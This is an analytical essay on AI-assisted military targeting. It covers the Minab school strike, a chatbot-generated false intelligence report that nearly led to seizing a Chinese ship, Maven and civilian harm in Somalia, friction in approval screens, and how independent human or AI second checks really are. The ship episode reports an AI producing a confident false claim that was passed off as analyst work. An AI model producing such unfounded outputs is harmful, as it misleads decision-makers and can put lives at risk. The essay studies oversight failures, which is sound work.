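Albergotti (2026) argued the opposite in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published less than three weeks after the attack. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign told him that the mistake lay with the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photos and build target lists long before a war.

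The Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance. The United States has compiled Central Command's list of these targets over decades, and military lawyers examine it. The military's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets instead. Human reviewers would also have looked at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for one.

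He also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. The school's existence was public knowledge, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, so an internet search could have prevented the attack.

The later accounts support much of this. The database entry was wrong before Maven existed, and a person's note about the changes got lost between two systems that people had failed to connect. Without Maven, the site would still have been listed as a base of the IRGC's naval division, one of Central Command's main targets. Planners might well have struck it, perhaps a few days later.

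Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, also holds the command responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that the command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. The Decoder reports that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting work.

Albergotti's argument that AI would have done better is weaker, because he compares what the staff did with what a machine might have done. A program built to search public records and compare images might have found the school. The software that Central Command used processed the site and, as far as public accounts show, did not flag a problem.

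Albergotti's article came out about six months before the inquiry officials described overreliance on Maven. Overreliance makes it harder to choose between blaming people and blaming AI, because it is a human error in using a machine. Albergotti himself writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. If so, people made the original mistake, and the reviewers lacked the information they needed to catch it.

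Accounts also differ on how much of the target list the software produced. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several unnamed sources who said that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, mainly scanning and summarising documents. The officials' account of the Minab site falls between these positions, since they say the site came from an existing human record and Maven helped move it into the first day's attack.

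Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a person made the final decision, and no public evidence contradicts him. The officials in the inquiry question how well people reviewed the target before somebody approved it, but they do not claim that software ordered the attack.

### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials. The government has never publicly accepted this. President Trump at first suggested Iran was to blame, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

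Central Command ordered a full investigation of the Iran school strike in March, and by September it had been nearly complete for several months. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some of them had earlier asked whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, according to Air Force Times. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not published the findings on 23 October, according to EconoTimes, and it does not seem to have released them in November.

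In September, the UN mission found that American forces had not done everything feasible to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The finding is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out, but it follows the wording of the duty to verify in Article 57. The walls and playground had stood for eight years, long enough to be detected, whereas a wall built the previous week might not have been detectable in time. The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report. When reporters asked separately about the strike, a senior administration official cited the continuing inquiry and added that "the United States does not target civilians". That statement addresses intent but not whether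 anyone checked the target properly.

### The Chinese ship

A few months after Minab, someone did catch an error in time. In the spring of 2026, during the war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to act, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026).

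The cargo claim came from a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave the chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, and it combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

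CNN's anonymous sources did not all confirm the same details. Four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Only one person said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

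The second use of AI may have been the more dangerous. People have at least some reason to doubt a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen, but in the official format it looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources, and officers are used to acting on such documents. At Minab the false claim was already in an official database, whereas here software quickly made a new false claim look similarly authoritative.

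Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, but nobody has reported what the analyst did to check the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where a claim came from.

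The officials who stopped the operation had real control, since their check changed the outcome. Public accounts do not explain what made them look again. If they did so because boarding a Chinese ship was an alarming prospect, the incident gives little reason to expect that reviewers would catch errors about ordinary targets. An error about one building on a list of 1,000 would not have attracted the same attention. One of CNN's sources said that such false outputs had occurred in the intelligence community before, and officials said that the government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before people act on it.

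### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Individual cases can't show whether AI-assisted targeting harms more or fewer civilians overall. Shabibi (2026) tries to answer this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, a study written for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties. The Intercept published it the same day, 18 November, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

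Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle Airbase, where American special forces were stationed, to December 2017. Shabibi uses this date to examine the effect on civilians over time, and he concludes that harm increased after Maven arrived. He finds no evidence for supporters' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

He cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, because the military classifies the number of Maven-aided strikes. The increase could therefore have other causes. In March 2017, nine months before the algorithms arrived, the first Trump administration loosened the rules for American strikes in Somalia. Looser rules can raise civilian deaths on their own, because there are more strikes and commanders accept more risk in each one. Investigators may also have become better at finding and recording deaths.

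An invented example shows how much the number of strikes matters. If 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in the years before a new system and 60 strikes kill 24 in the years after, deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. A supporter could call the system more precise, and a critic could reply that the military would not have carried out 60 strikes without it. Both could be right, and neither figure shows how much of the change came from the software and how much from the new rules.

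Shabibi's finding of no evidence that civilian deaths fell is therefore better supported than any suggestion that Maven caused the rise. The finding is still useful, because supporters have often argued for adopting Maven on the grounds that it reduces civilian deaths. To test that claim properly, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with strikes that didn't, from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets.

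Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was directed at Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

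The same ability to spot what people overlook had impressed Maven's team when the software found a person hiding in bushes. In Syria, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road but could not establish who was inside. The commander had to judge that himself, and the military has not disclosed what he based his judgment on.

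## Does deliberate friction make review better?

The US military called off its operation against the Chinese ship because officials took a second look at the report. Deliberate friction is a step that designers add to try to make reviewers take that second look every time before approving. It can be a delay, a question or a required first judgment.

The value of deliberate friction depends on what the reviewer has to do. An "Are you sure?" box slows an approval by a second, but the reviewer can click it without learning anything about the target. A useful step gives the reviewer a task whose result is likely to differ if the recommendation is wrong.

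### Six ways to slow an approval

A screen could make the reviewer judge the timber lorry before showing that software has labelled it a missile launcher. It would play the drone video without the yellow box and offer three buttons: "launcher", "other vehicle" and "can't tell". The system's answer would appear once the reviewer had pressed one, and a disagreement would give the reviewer a reason to look again. The West Point cadets worked in this order. However, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that the person and the machine still analyse the case separately, so the reviewer has to make sense of the machine's answer afterwards, starting from a first guess that may be wrong.

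A simpler option is a timer that keeps the approve button disabled for 30 seconds while the video and reports are open. This gives the reviewer time to check them, but a busy reviewer may use that time to work on the next item in the queue.

The screen could also keep the button locked until the reviewer answers a question such as "What would change this assessment?" A good answer for the lorry would be "footage of someone loading timber", because the reviewer can then search for it. A reflection machine is software that extends this idea by generating questions from the data and the user's own reasoning. It makes no recommendations. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, suggest using reflection machines at decision points along the kill chain to prompt thought, not to add another layer of authorisation.

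The software could also show reviewers the strongest case against its recommendation. A panel headed "Why this may not be a launcher" might show that the satellite image is nine days old and that a nearby camera filmed a crane loading logs. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman call such warnings defeaters. The image's age is an undercutting defeater because it casts doubt on the data behind the recommendation, while the crane is a rebutting defeater because it supports a different conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. But the software has to find the contrary evidence first. If it has already discarded evidence such as the crane footage as unimportant, the panel will be empty, which could reassure the reviewer.

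The system could also list the evidence for and against "launcher" and for and against "lorry" without giving a verdict, leaving the reviewer to decide. Researchers call this evaluative AI. Holmberg and colleagues note that the software usually still produces the evidence on its own, so the reviewer may never learn what it left out.

Finally, a commander could cap approvals. For example, once a cell has approved 12 targets in an hour, the approval button could stop working until the next hour. Reviewers would have less reason to hurry, since faster review would no longer lead to more strikes. The cap has to count targets rather than signatures, because reviewers could otherwise get round it by bundling several targets into one approval.

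Natali (2024), in *Frictional AI*, sorts designs of this kind into four "protocols", which she developed mainly for medical diagnosis:

- The adjunct protocol makes the AI a source of second opinions. It includes judging first and waiting for the advice.
- The judicial protocol presents conflicting views with arguments for each, much as opposing lawyers would. One model might argue for "launcher" and another for "lorry".
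- The cautious protocol offers several possible answers with a confidence level for each, and lets the system give no answer when it is too uncertain.
- The comparative protocol shows similar past cases and how they turned out.

The comparative protocol would be hard to use in war because a missile may destroy the evidence of what a vehicle was, whereas a hospital can often establish later whether a bone was broken. If the database records every past strike on a "launcher" as a success, the comparison will only repeat old mistakes.

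### The meal experiment

In the best-known trial of friction, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three times out of four.

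Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for steps that interrupt quick, automatic thinking. They had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its advice 64 percent of the time if they saw it at once. With forcing functions, this fell to 48 percent, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 percent. Without AI, 49 percent found the right ingredient on the same questions, so forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

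The three designs did about equally well, although the trial may have been too small to reveal a modest difference. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest. The benefit also varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy such thinking and from 3 to 6 percent among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone.

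Over all the questions, friction made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. We can estimate by how much:

| | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct when the AI was wrong (a quarter of questions) | 8% | 27% |
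| Correct when the AI was right (three quarters, estimated) | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% |

The five-point loss is a rough figure and may be partly noise. If it is real, friction does more harm relative to its benefit as the machine improves. If a targeting system made 1,000 recommendations and 10 were wrong, friction with the same effects would keep people from following one or two of the wrong ones but lead to about 50 extra mistakes on the 990 right ones.

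Deliberate friction could still be worthwhile in a command centre, because a mistaken approval can kill civilians, while a mistaken refusal often causes only a delay or a lost target. But a commander who adds friction should know that reviewers will also reject some good advice.

### Later trials

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions similar to "What would change this assessment?" They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for instance a missing step.

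One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan from a list that included a false option. Another considered how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. The assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit and may have been worse than doing one.

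Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so reviewers' opinions may be a poor guide to which kind of friction works. The assumptions group was also more likely than the control group to change its rating of the AI's work, but the effect was small. For the lorry, the result suggests asking the reviewer which assumption the label "launcher" depends on, rather than asking them to imagine a different scene, though applying a result from writing tasks to targeting is a fairly large extrapolation.

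Withholding information is less promising. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which people received an AI's suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

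Full explanations do not always help. *AI Watchdog (2026)* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation of a path through a network is easy to check against the picture, but an explanation of why a man is probably a militant may be harder to check than the original reports. This suggests that designers should make checking easier, for example by putting the original video one click away, as well as making approval harder.

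Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested instructions given to participants before they chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants told about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, while those reminded that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although this is only a correlation.

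The result for responsibility seems to conflict with an older experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for just one part of the task. The difference may be that a general reminder of responsibility has little effect, while expecting to answer for wrong decisions has more. An officer whose unit counts only targets per day has the kind of narrow accountability that did not reduce errors in the experiment.

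Some evidence from medicine is encouraging. Natali reports that doctors looking for fractures made 10 percent fewer diagnostic errors when the system showed them similar past cases. Some still followed wrong suggestions, and trainees did so more often than specialists. She describes these findings as preliminary.

Other medical trials found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The interventions failed particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. *If I Had All the Time in the World (2023)*, a study of ophthalmologists' views on such measures, lists a 2014 controlled trial whose title reports the "ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies" in diagnosis.

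The psychiatric result is worrying because judging whether a patient will become violent resembles judging whether a stranger is a threat. In the meal experiment, a second look at the photograph could reveal the answer. A psychiatric file may not contain the answer, in which case thinking for longer may not help. The same could be true of a target file on a suspected militant.

### What carries over to a command centre

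The trials suggest that friction is most likely to help when the reviewer can see evidence that would expose the error, as an analyst can when comparing a label with a video. If a lawyer receives only a summary, a 30-second wait would just give the lawyer longer to read it.

It is less clear whether the effects would be as large in a command centre. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, and a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, whereas a targeting officer may work with a system for months and rarely see it fail. Participants also had little time to get used to the forced step, so short trials probably overstate how well friction works after months of use.

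Officers may tolerate friction better than the people in these trials. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in medicine and law to accept it when the stakes are high, whereas ordinary users typically abandon systems that demand effort. The same is plausible for soldiers, although they often can't abandon a system and may look for shortcuts instead.

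Researchers have mostly tested friction on one person working with one system, but La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, discuss a problem it can cause across whole organisations. In a command centre, a delay at the analyst's desk leaves less time for the targeteer and the lawyer. If all of them get the same prompt, each may also assume that somebody else has answered it properly. La Rosa and Beretta suggest research into adapting friction to the authority people hold at each level, but they have not tested the idea.

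### How friction fails

Reviewers can get used to deliberate friction and respond to it without thinking. *What Designing AI Taught Me About Why Psychiatrists Ignore It* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes a nurse swiping away a dashboard of patient-risk alerts without looking at it. Similarly, a reviewer who has to answer "What would change this assessment?" forty times a day may soon type "new imagery" every time. The log would then show forty answers that look considered, and a commander who trusted it would be worse off than one who knew that nobody was checking.

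Jovchevski and colleagues accept that any required reflection can become a formality. They propose follow-up questions that vary unpredictably and depend on what the reviewer has just written. A reviewer who types "new imagery" might then have to say what the imagery would need to show. Such questions make stock answers harder to give but take more time. They also warn that a reviewer and a language model may adapt to each other over months until the questions become easy.

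Friction can also overload people. If the panel of contrary evidence lists 15 minor doubts about every target, reviewers can easily miss a serious one. And if a reviewer has only 20 seconds for each target, as one officer said of Lavender, a question that takes 10 seconds takes up half the review. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if Lavender's operators had no time to verify anything, their errors should be attributed to wrongful use of the system rather than to automation bias. In that situation, reducing the number of targets would help more than adding a prompt.

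Some people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, as opposed to the weak kind, in which people never look for such evidence. They cite a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made this mistake.

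The same thing may have happened in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, operators had noticed that some displays were wrong but still followed the system's threat classification. A step that only shows the reviewer evidence would not have been enough. The reviewer also needs reason to believe the machine can be wrong, which may be why the error warnings in the hiring experiment helped.

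Too much doubt can be equally harmful. On the Vincennes, the combat system correctly showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew misread the data under stress. A screen that listed reasons to doubt those data could have made the crew more confident in their mistake. A designer might therefore require more friction for decisions to fire than to hold fire, whatever the machine recommends.

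### The case against delay

The obvious objection to deliberate friction is that delay can get people killed. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and an incoming missile leaves a ship's crew even less time. An enemy who knows that a headquarters always pauses could also plan around the pause. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering* argues that the advantage comes from letting authority shift between people and machines as the tempo, uncertainty and risk of escalation change. A fixed delay would hinder those shifts.

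Some advocates of friction acknowledge that it may not suit urgent decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend their tools only for tasks without severe time pressure. La Rosa and Beretta warn that waiting and judging first may be useless or even harmful when time is critical.

The usual reply is that only irreversible steps need slowing. It draws on "strategic latency", an idea from a 2026 working paper by Burak Oktenli, listed as an independent researcher on The Cove, an Australian Army website. Oktenli worries that command arrangements can drift from "centaurs", in which a person leads and AI helps, to "minotaurs", in which AI leads and a person signs off. He expects this drift to be fastest in a crisis and would keep deliberate delays as a safeguard. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) similarly proposes compulsory human review at points where a conflict could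 escalate and structured delays for especially risky decisions.

Such a delay can be short compared with the time that software saves. If a staff needs 60 minutes to find and prepare a target by hand and 5 minutes with software, a two-minute pause before the strike still leaves a saving of 53 minutes instead of 55. The software can still merge sensor data and sort detections at full speed.

Whether an action can be reversed is a poor guide to where to require a pause. Holding fire can also be irreversible if an incoming missile then hits the ship. Sending aircraft to intercept a foreign vessel looks reversible because they can turn back, but the other side may respond before they turn back.

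A more useful approach is to compare the wrong strikes a pause prevents with the targets that escape during it. Suppose reviewers would wrongly approve 2 targets in every 100, and a one-minute step stops a quarter of these errors, roughly the reduction in overreliance in the meal experiment. The step then prevents one wrong strike in every 200 approvals. If one target in 100 escapes during that minute, two targets escape for each wrong strike prevented. That may be too many when the targets are launchers about to fire on a city. Warehouses can't escape, so pausing before striking them only takes up staff time.

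The source of the time pressure also matters. Amoroso and colleagues give nuclear early warning as a case where time is inherently short and no rule can create more of it. The rush in Minab, by contrast, came from a decision about how to open the war. The school there could not move, so an extra minute would have lost nothing.

A pause might also prevent an unnecessary crisis. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), on military warning systems in Asia, argues that stability may depend on ensuring that "warning does not outrun understanding". This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much a given delay reduces the risk of escalation. Strategic latency is also an argument that Oktenli's paper does not test.

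### One approval screen, redesigned

An approval screen might show a map symbol, the label "launcher, 94%", three aircraft ranked by time to strike, and a large "approve" button. If the fastest aircraft is already selected, an officer could approve the strike in five seconds without seeing the vehicle.

A better screen would add four steps. The times are estimates, and a force would have to measure its own:

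| Step | What the reviewer does | Added time |
|---|---|---:|
| Judge first | Watches a short clip without the label and chooses "launcher", "other vehicle" or "can't tell" | 20 seconds |
| See the case against | Reads the system's label, the date of each image and the strongest contrary evidence | 15 seconds |
| Find the weak assumption | Picks the assumption that the label depends on from a short list with one false option | 20 seconds |
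| Choose an action | Selects "strike", "look again" or "return to analysts", with nothing preselected | 5 seconds |

The trials give some support to the first and third steps. The second is supported mainly by argument, but it takes little effort and could reveal that data is old. At Minab, it would at least have put the age of the satellite imagery on the screen.

Ghosh and colleagues found that combining exercises may backfire, so the assumption question should appear only when it is most likely to help. The software could show it when the reviewer's first judgment differs from the label or an important source is older than a set limit. A routine approval would then take 40 extra seconds and a doubtful one 60, for an average of 44 if one target in five triggers the question.

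The screen has no compulsory timer. In Buçinca and colleagues' trial, making people wait 30 seconds was not detectably better than having them judge before seeing the machine's answer. Judging first also leaves a record of the reviewer's initial view. An hourly cap on approvals does not lengthen any single review, but the commander has to set it low enough to give reviewers time to complete the steps properly.

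Most of the added time comes later, when the friction works and a reviewer asks for another look. If this happens with one target in ten and takes ten minutes each time, it adds an average of a minute per target. For 1,000 targets, the four steps would take about 12 hours of staff time and the extra looks about 17. Split among ten reviewers, the total is just under three hours each. A force planning a campaign probably has time for this, but a crew under missile attack doesn't.

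The screen therefore needs a way to skip the steps in an emergency. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to change settings without permission, and a bypass key would be easy to abuse. The commander could limit the key to defence against an attack already under way and have the system record every use. The extra steps no longer protect anyone if officers also use the key on targets such as warehouses to clear the queue before their shift ends.

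## What makes a second check independent?

A force can redesign the approval screen, and it can also ask someone else to check the target. But several groups of specialists reviewed the site at Minab, and the missiles still hit a school.

Engineers have seen this problem in machines. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems. Each system was a backup for the others, but one explosion could damage all three.

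Verification is independent when its data, methods and incentives differ enough from those of the first assessment that it can avoid the same errors. Without that difference, an extra reviewer may add very little.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two reviewers each miss a wrong recommendation with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same errors. The probability that both miss is:

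p² + r · p(1 − p)

The p² is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss. The rest is the extra risk from shared errors, and it grows in proportion to r. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of wrong recommendations, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Errors that get through, per 1,000 wrong recommendations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
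| 1 | 10% | 100 |

One reviewer alone would let 100 errors through. A second reviewer would catch 90 of those if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but only 45 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

A correlation that high can arise without either reviewer copying the other. Suppose 53 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations come from false database entries that both reviewers trust, and each reviewer misses another 47 through ordinary slips. Each then misses 100, and the correlation is about 0.5. The slips rarely coincide, so the second reviewer catches nearly all of the first one's. But both miss the 53 recommendations based on false entries, and so would any additional reviewer who trusted the same database.

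A worse second reviewer who sees different evidence can therefore be more useful than a better one who sees the same evidence as the first. If the second reviewer misses 30 percent of errors, independently of the first, 30 of the 1,000 get through instead of 55. Nobody has published miss rates or correlations for real targeting staffs, so we don't know how much weaker a chain of five reviews usually is than it appears.

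### Five ways to be independent

Different data matter most, because even a skilled analyst can't find a fact that the evidence doesn't contain. If one analyst has labelled the timber lorry a missile launcher from a nine-day-old image, a second analyst should look at a new image or the camera archive. Analysts can easily lose this independence without noticing, since one source can appear on several screens. A new satellite image also helps less if the software has already put the old database label on it.

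The second check can also use a different method. One analyst might judge the vehicle by its shape, while another follows it for an hour to see whether it visits sawmills or ammunition depots. Two analysts who start from the same detection model's output share its blind spots. Both checks must address the same question. A lawyer who asks whether a naval facility is a lawful target is not checking whether the building is a naval facility.

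Reviewers should also not see the first verdict before reaching their own. They can learn it from a colleague who asks "Can you confirm this launcher?" or from a map symbol that has already changed. Hiding the label may not be enough, because reviewers may infer from receiving a file that somebody thinks it shows a target. A unit could mix in some sites that nobody has nominated, though this would add work.

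A separate chain of command protects reviewers from the officer whose proposed target they might reject. An organisation chart can show this separation when it doesn't exist in practice, for instance if the commander who wants the strike also decides which targets the outside team sees. Central Command's civilian-harm team took no part in the planning for Iran, so its separate role made no difference at Minab. An outside reviewer needs the power to delay a strike, or at least to require a more senior officer to decide.

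Finally, the second reviewer should gain nothing from approving a target quickly. Steven Feldstein told Newsweek that armed forces mainly use targeting systems for "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible", and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If a force judges both reviewers by the number of targets they approve, both have a reason to skip the same slow check. A deadline can have the same effect even without a quota.

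### Do two people catch more than one?

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran an early test of whether a second person reduces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in two-person crews. An automated aid announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

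On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31 percent of the events independently, both would miss only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, such a large improvement would very probably have shown up, although a small one might not have. The results also appeared in a journal as Skitka and colleagues (2000), *Automation bias and errors*.

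The second person was only partly a reviewer, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through while helping to monitor the flight. The result is therefore weaker evidence about two attentive reviewers, but it may be more relevant to a command centre, where the second reviewer usually has other work too. A parallel NASA study found that professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

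The experiment also tested simple remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

Another experiment in the report suggests why the second person added so little. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Both members of a crew relied on the same aid, so they probably stopped watching the same gauges. A second reviewer who works without the machine's output might therefore catch more of its omissions than one who sees it. But on the 88 events where the aid was right, students who had it responded correctly to about 83, compared with about 72 for those without it. A unit would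 probably do best with one reviewer who uses the software and another who doesn't.

People may also make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals when spotting brief flashes on a screen. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) applied the idea to automation in two experiments, in which people cross-checked a system alone or with a partner. The experiments also tested individual feedback as a remedy, but such feedback would be hard to provide in war.

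None of these participants was choosing targets, and the crews in Skitka's experiment sat together and watched the same display. The results give good reason to doubt that a second signature halves the risk, but they don't show that a second reviewer with separate evidence would be equally ineffective.

### What changed after Minab

On 22 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven since the school strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises the report, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command now uses more open sources on civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

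The open sources are the most promising change because they provide different data. Livingstone reported that the Minab school had its own website and was active on social media. An analyst who saw these pages beside the database entry would have had reason to doubt the entry, even without noticing the wall in the satellite images.

The AI that re-examines intelligence is harder to judge. The New Indian Express describes it as a way to find information that could disqualify a target, which is the right task for a second check. But public accounts don't specify whether it assesses a site before reading the existing label, how often it raises an alarm or how many known errors it would catch. The same company built the system and the check on it, and the command that wants the strikes uses both.

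Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative database. If Maven flags the school and an analyst removes it from this week's list, the database entry stays the same unless someone also changes it. Another staff could then find the site listed as a "naval facility" next year and nominate it again. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The 2019 note about the school was lost because of a similar missing connection.

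The new function could also encourage automation bias. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven for such warnings even before the change. The absence of a warning is better evidence now, but reviewers may trust it far more than is justified. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could miss events but still stopped looking for the ones it didn't announce.

The Yeshiva World writes that some defence officials and outside experts remain concerned that wrong or outdated intelligence could lead to more deadly errors. The Russian site 72news.ru, relaying RIA Novosti's version of the same Bloomberg report, goes further, writing that they privately consider the chance of a repeat still high. Neither account names these people or gives a probability, so the warning is informed opinion. It is still plausible, because the changes add a way to notice bad entries but do not remove them.

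### When one AI checks another

The independence of an AI check on an AI recommendation depends largely on what information the second system is given. If it receives the file on Minab and is asked whether an IRGC naval facility is a valid target, it will probably agree with the first system. If the same model instead receives only the coordinates, recent images and access to public websites, and is asked what is there, it could find a school.

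A model from another company can still make many of the same errors as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two answers to a question and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

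Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If r is 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula describes how much information the votes contain, and doesn't directly give the chance that a majority is right.

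Errors were much less similar between strong and weak models, with an average correlation of only 0.07. On these figures, two leading models would both be wrong in about 5 percent of cases, compared with a little under 4 percent for a leading model paired with a much weaker one that is wrong about a third of the time. But the mixed pair would disagree in about 35 percent of cases, compared with only 6 percent for the two leading models. With 1,000 targets, a person would have to settle about 350 disagreements instead of 60, and most of the extra ones would be false alarms.

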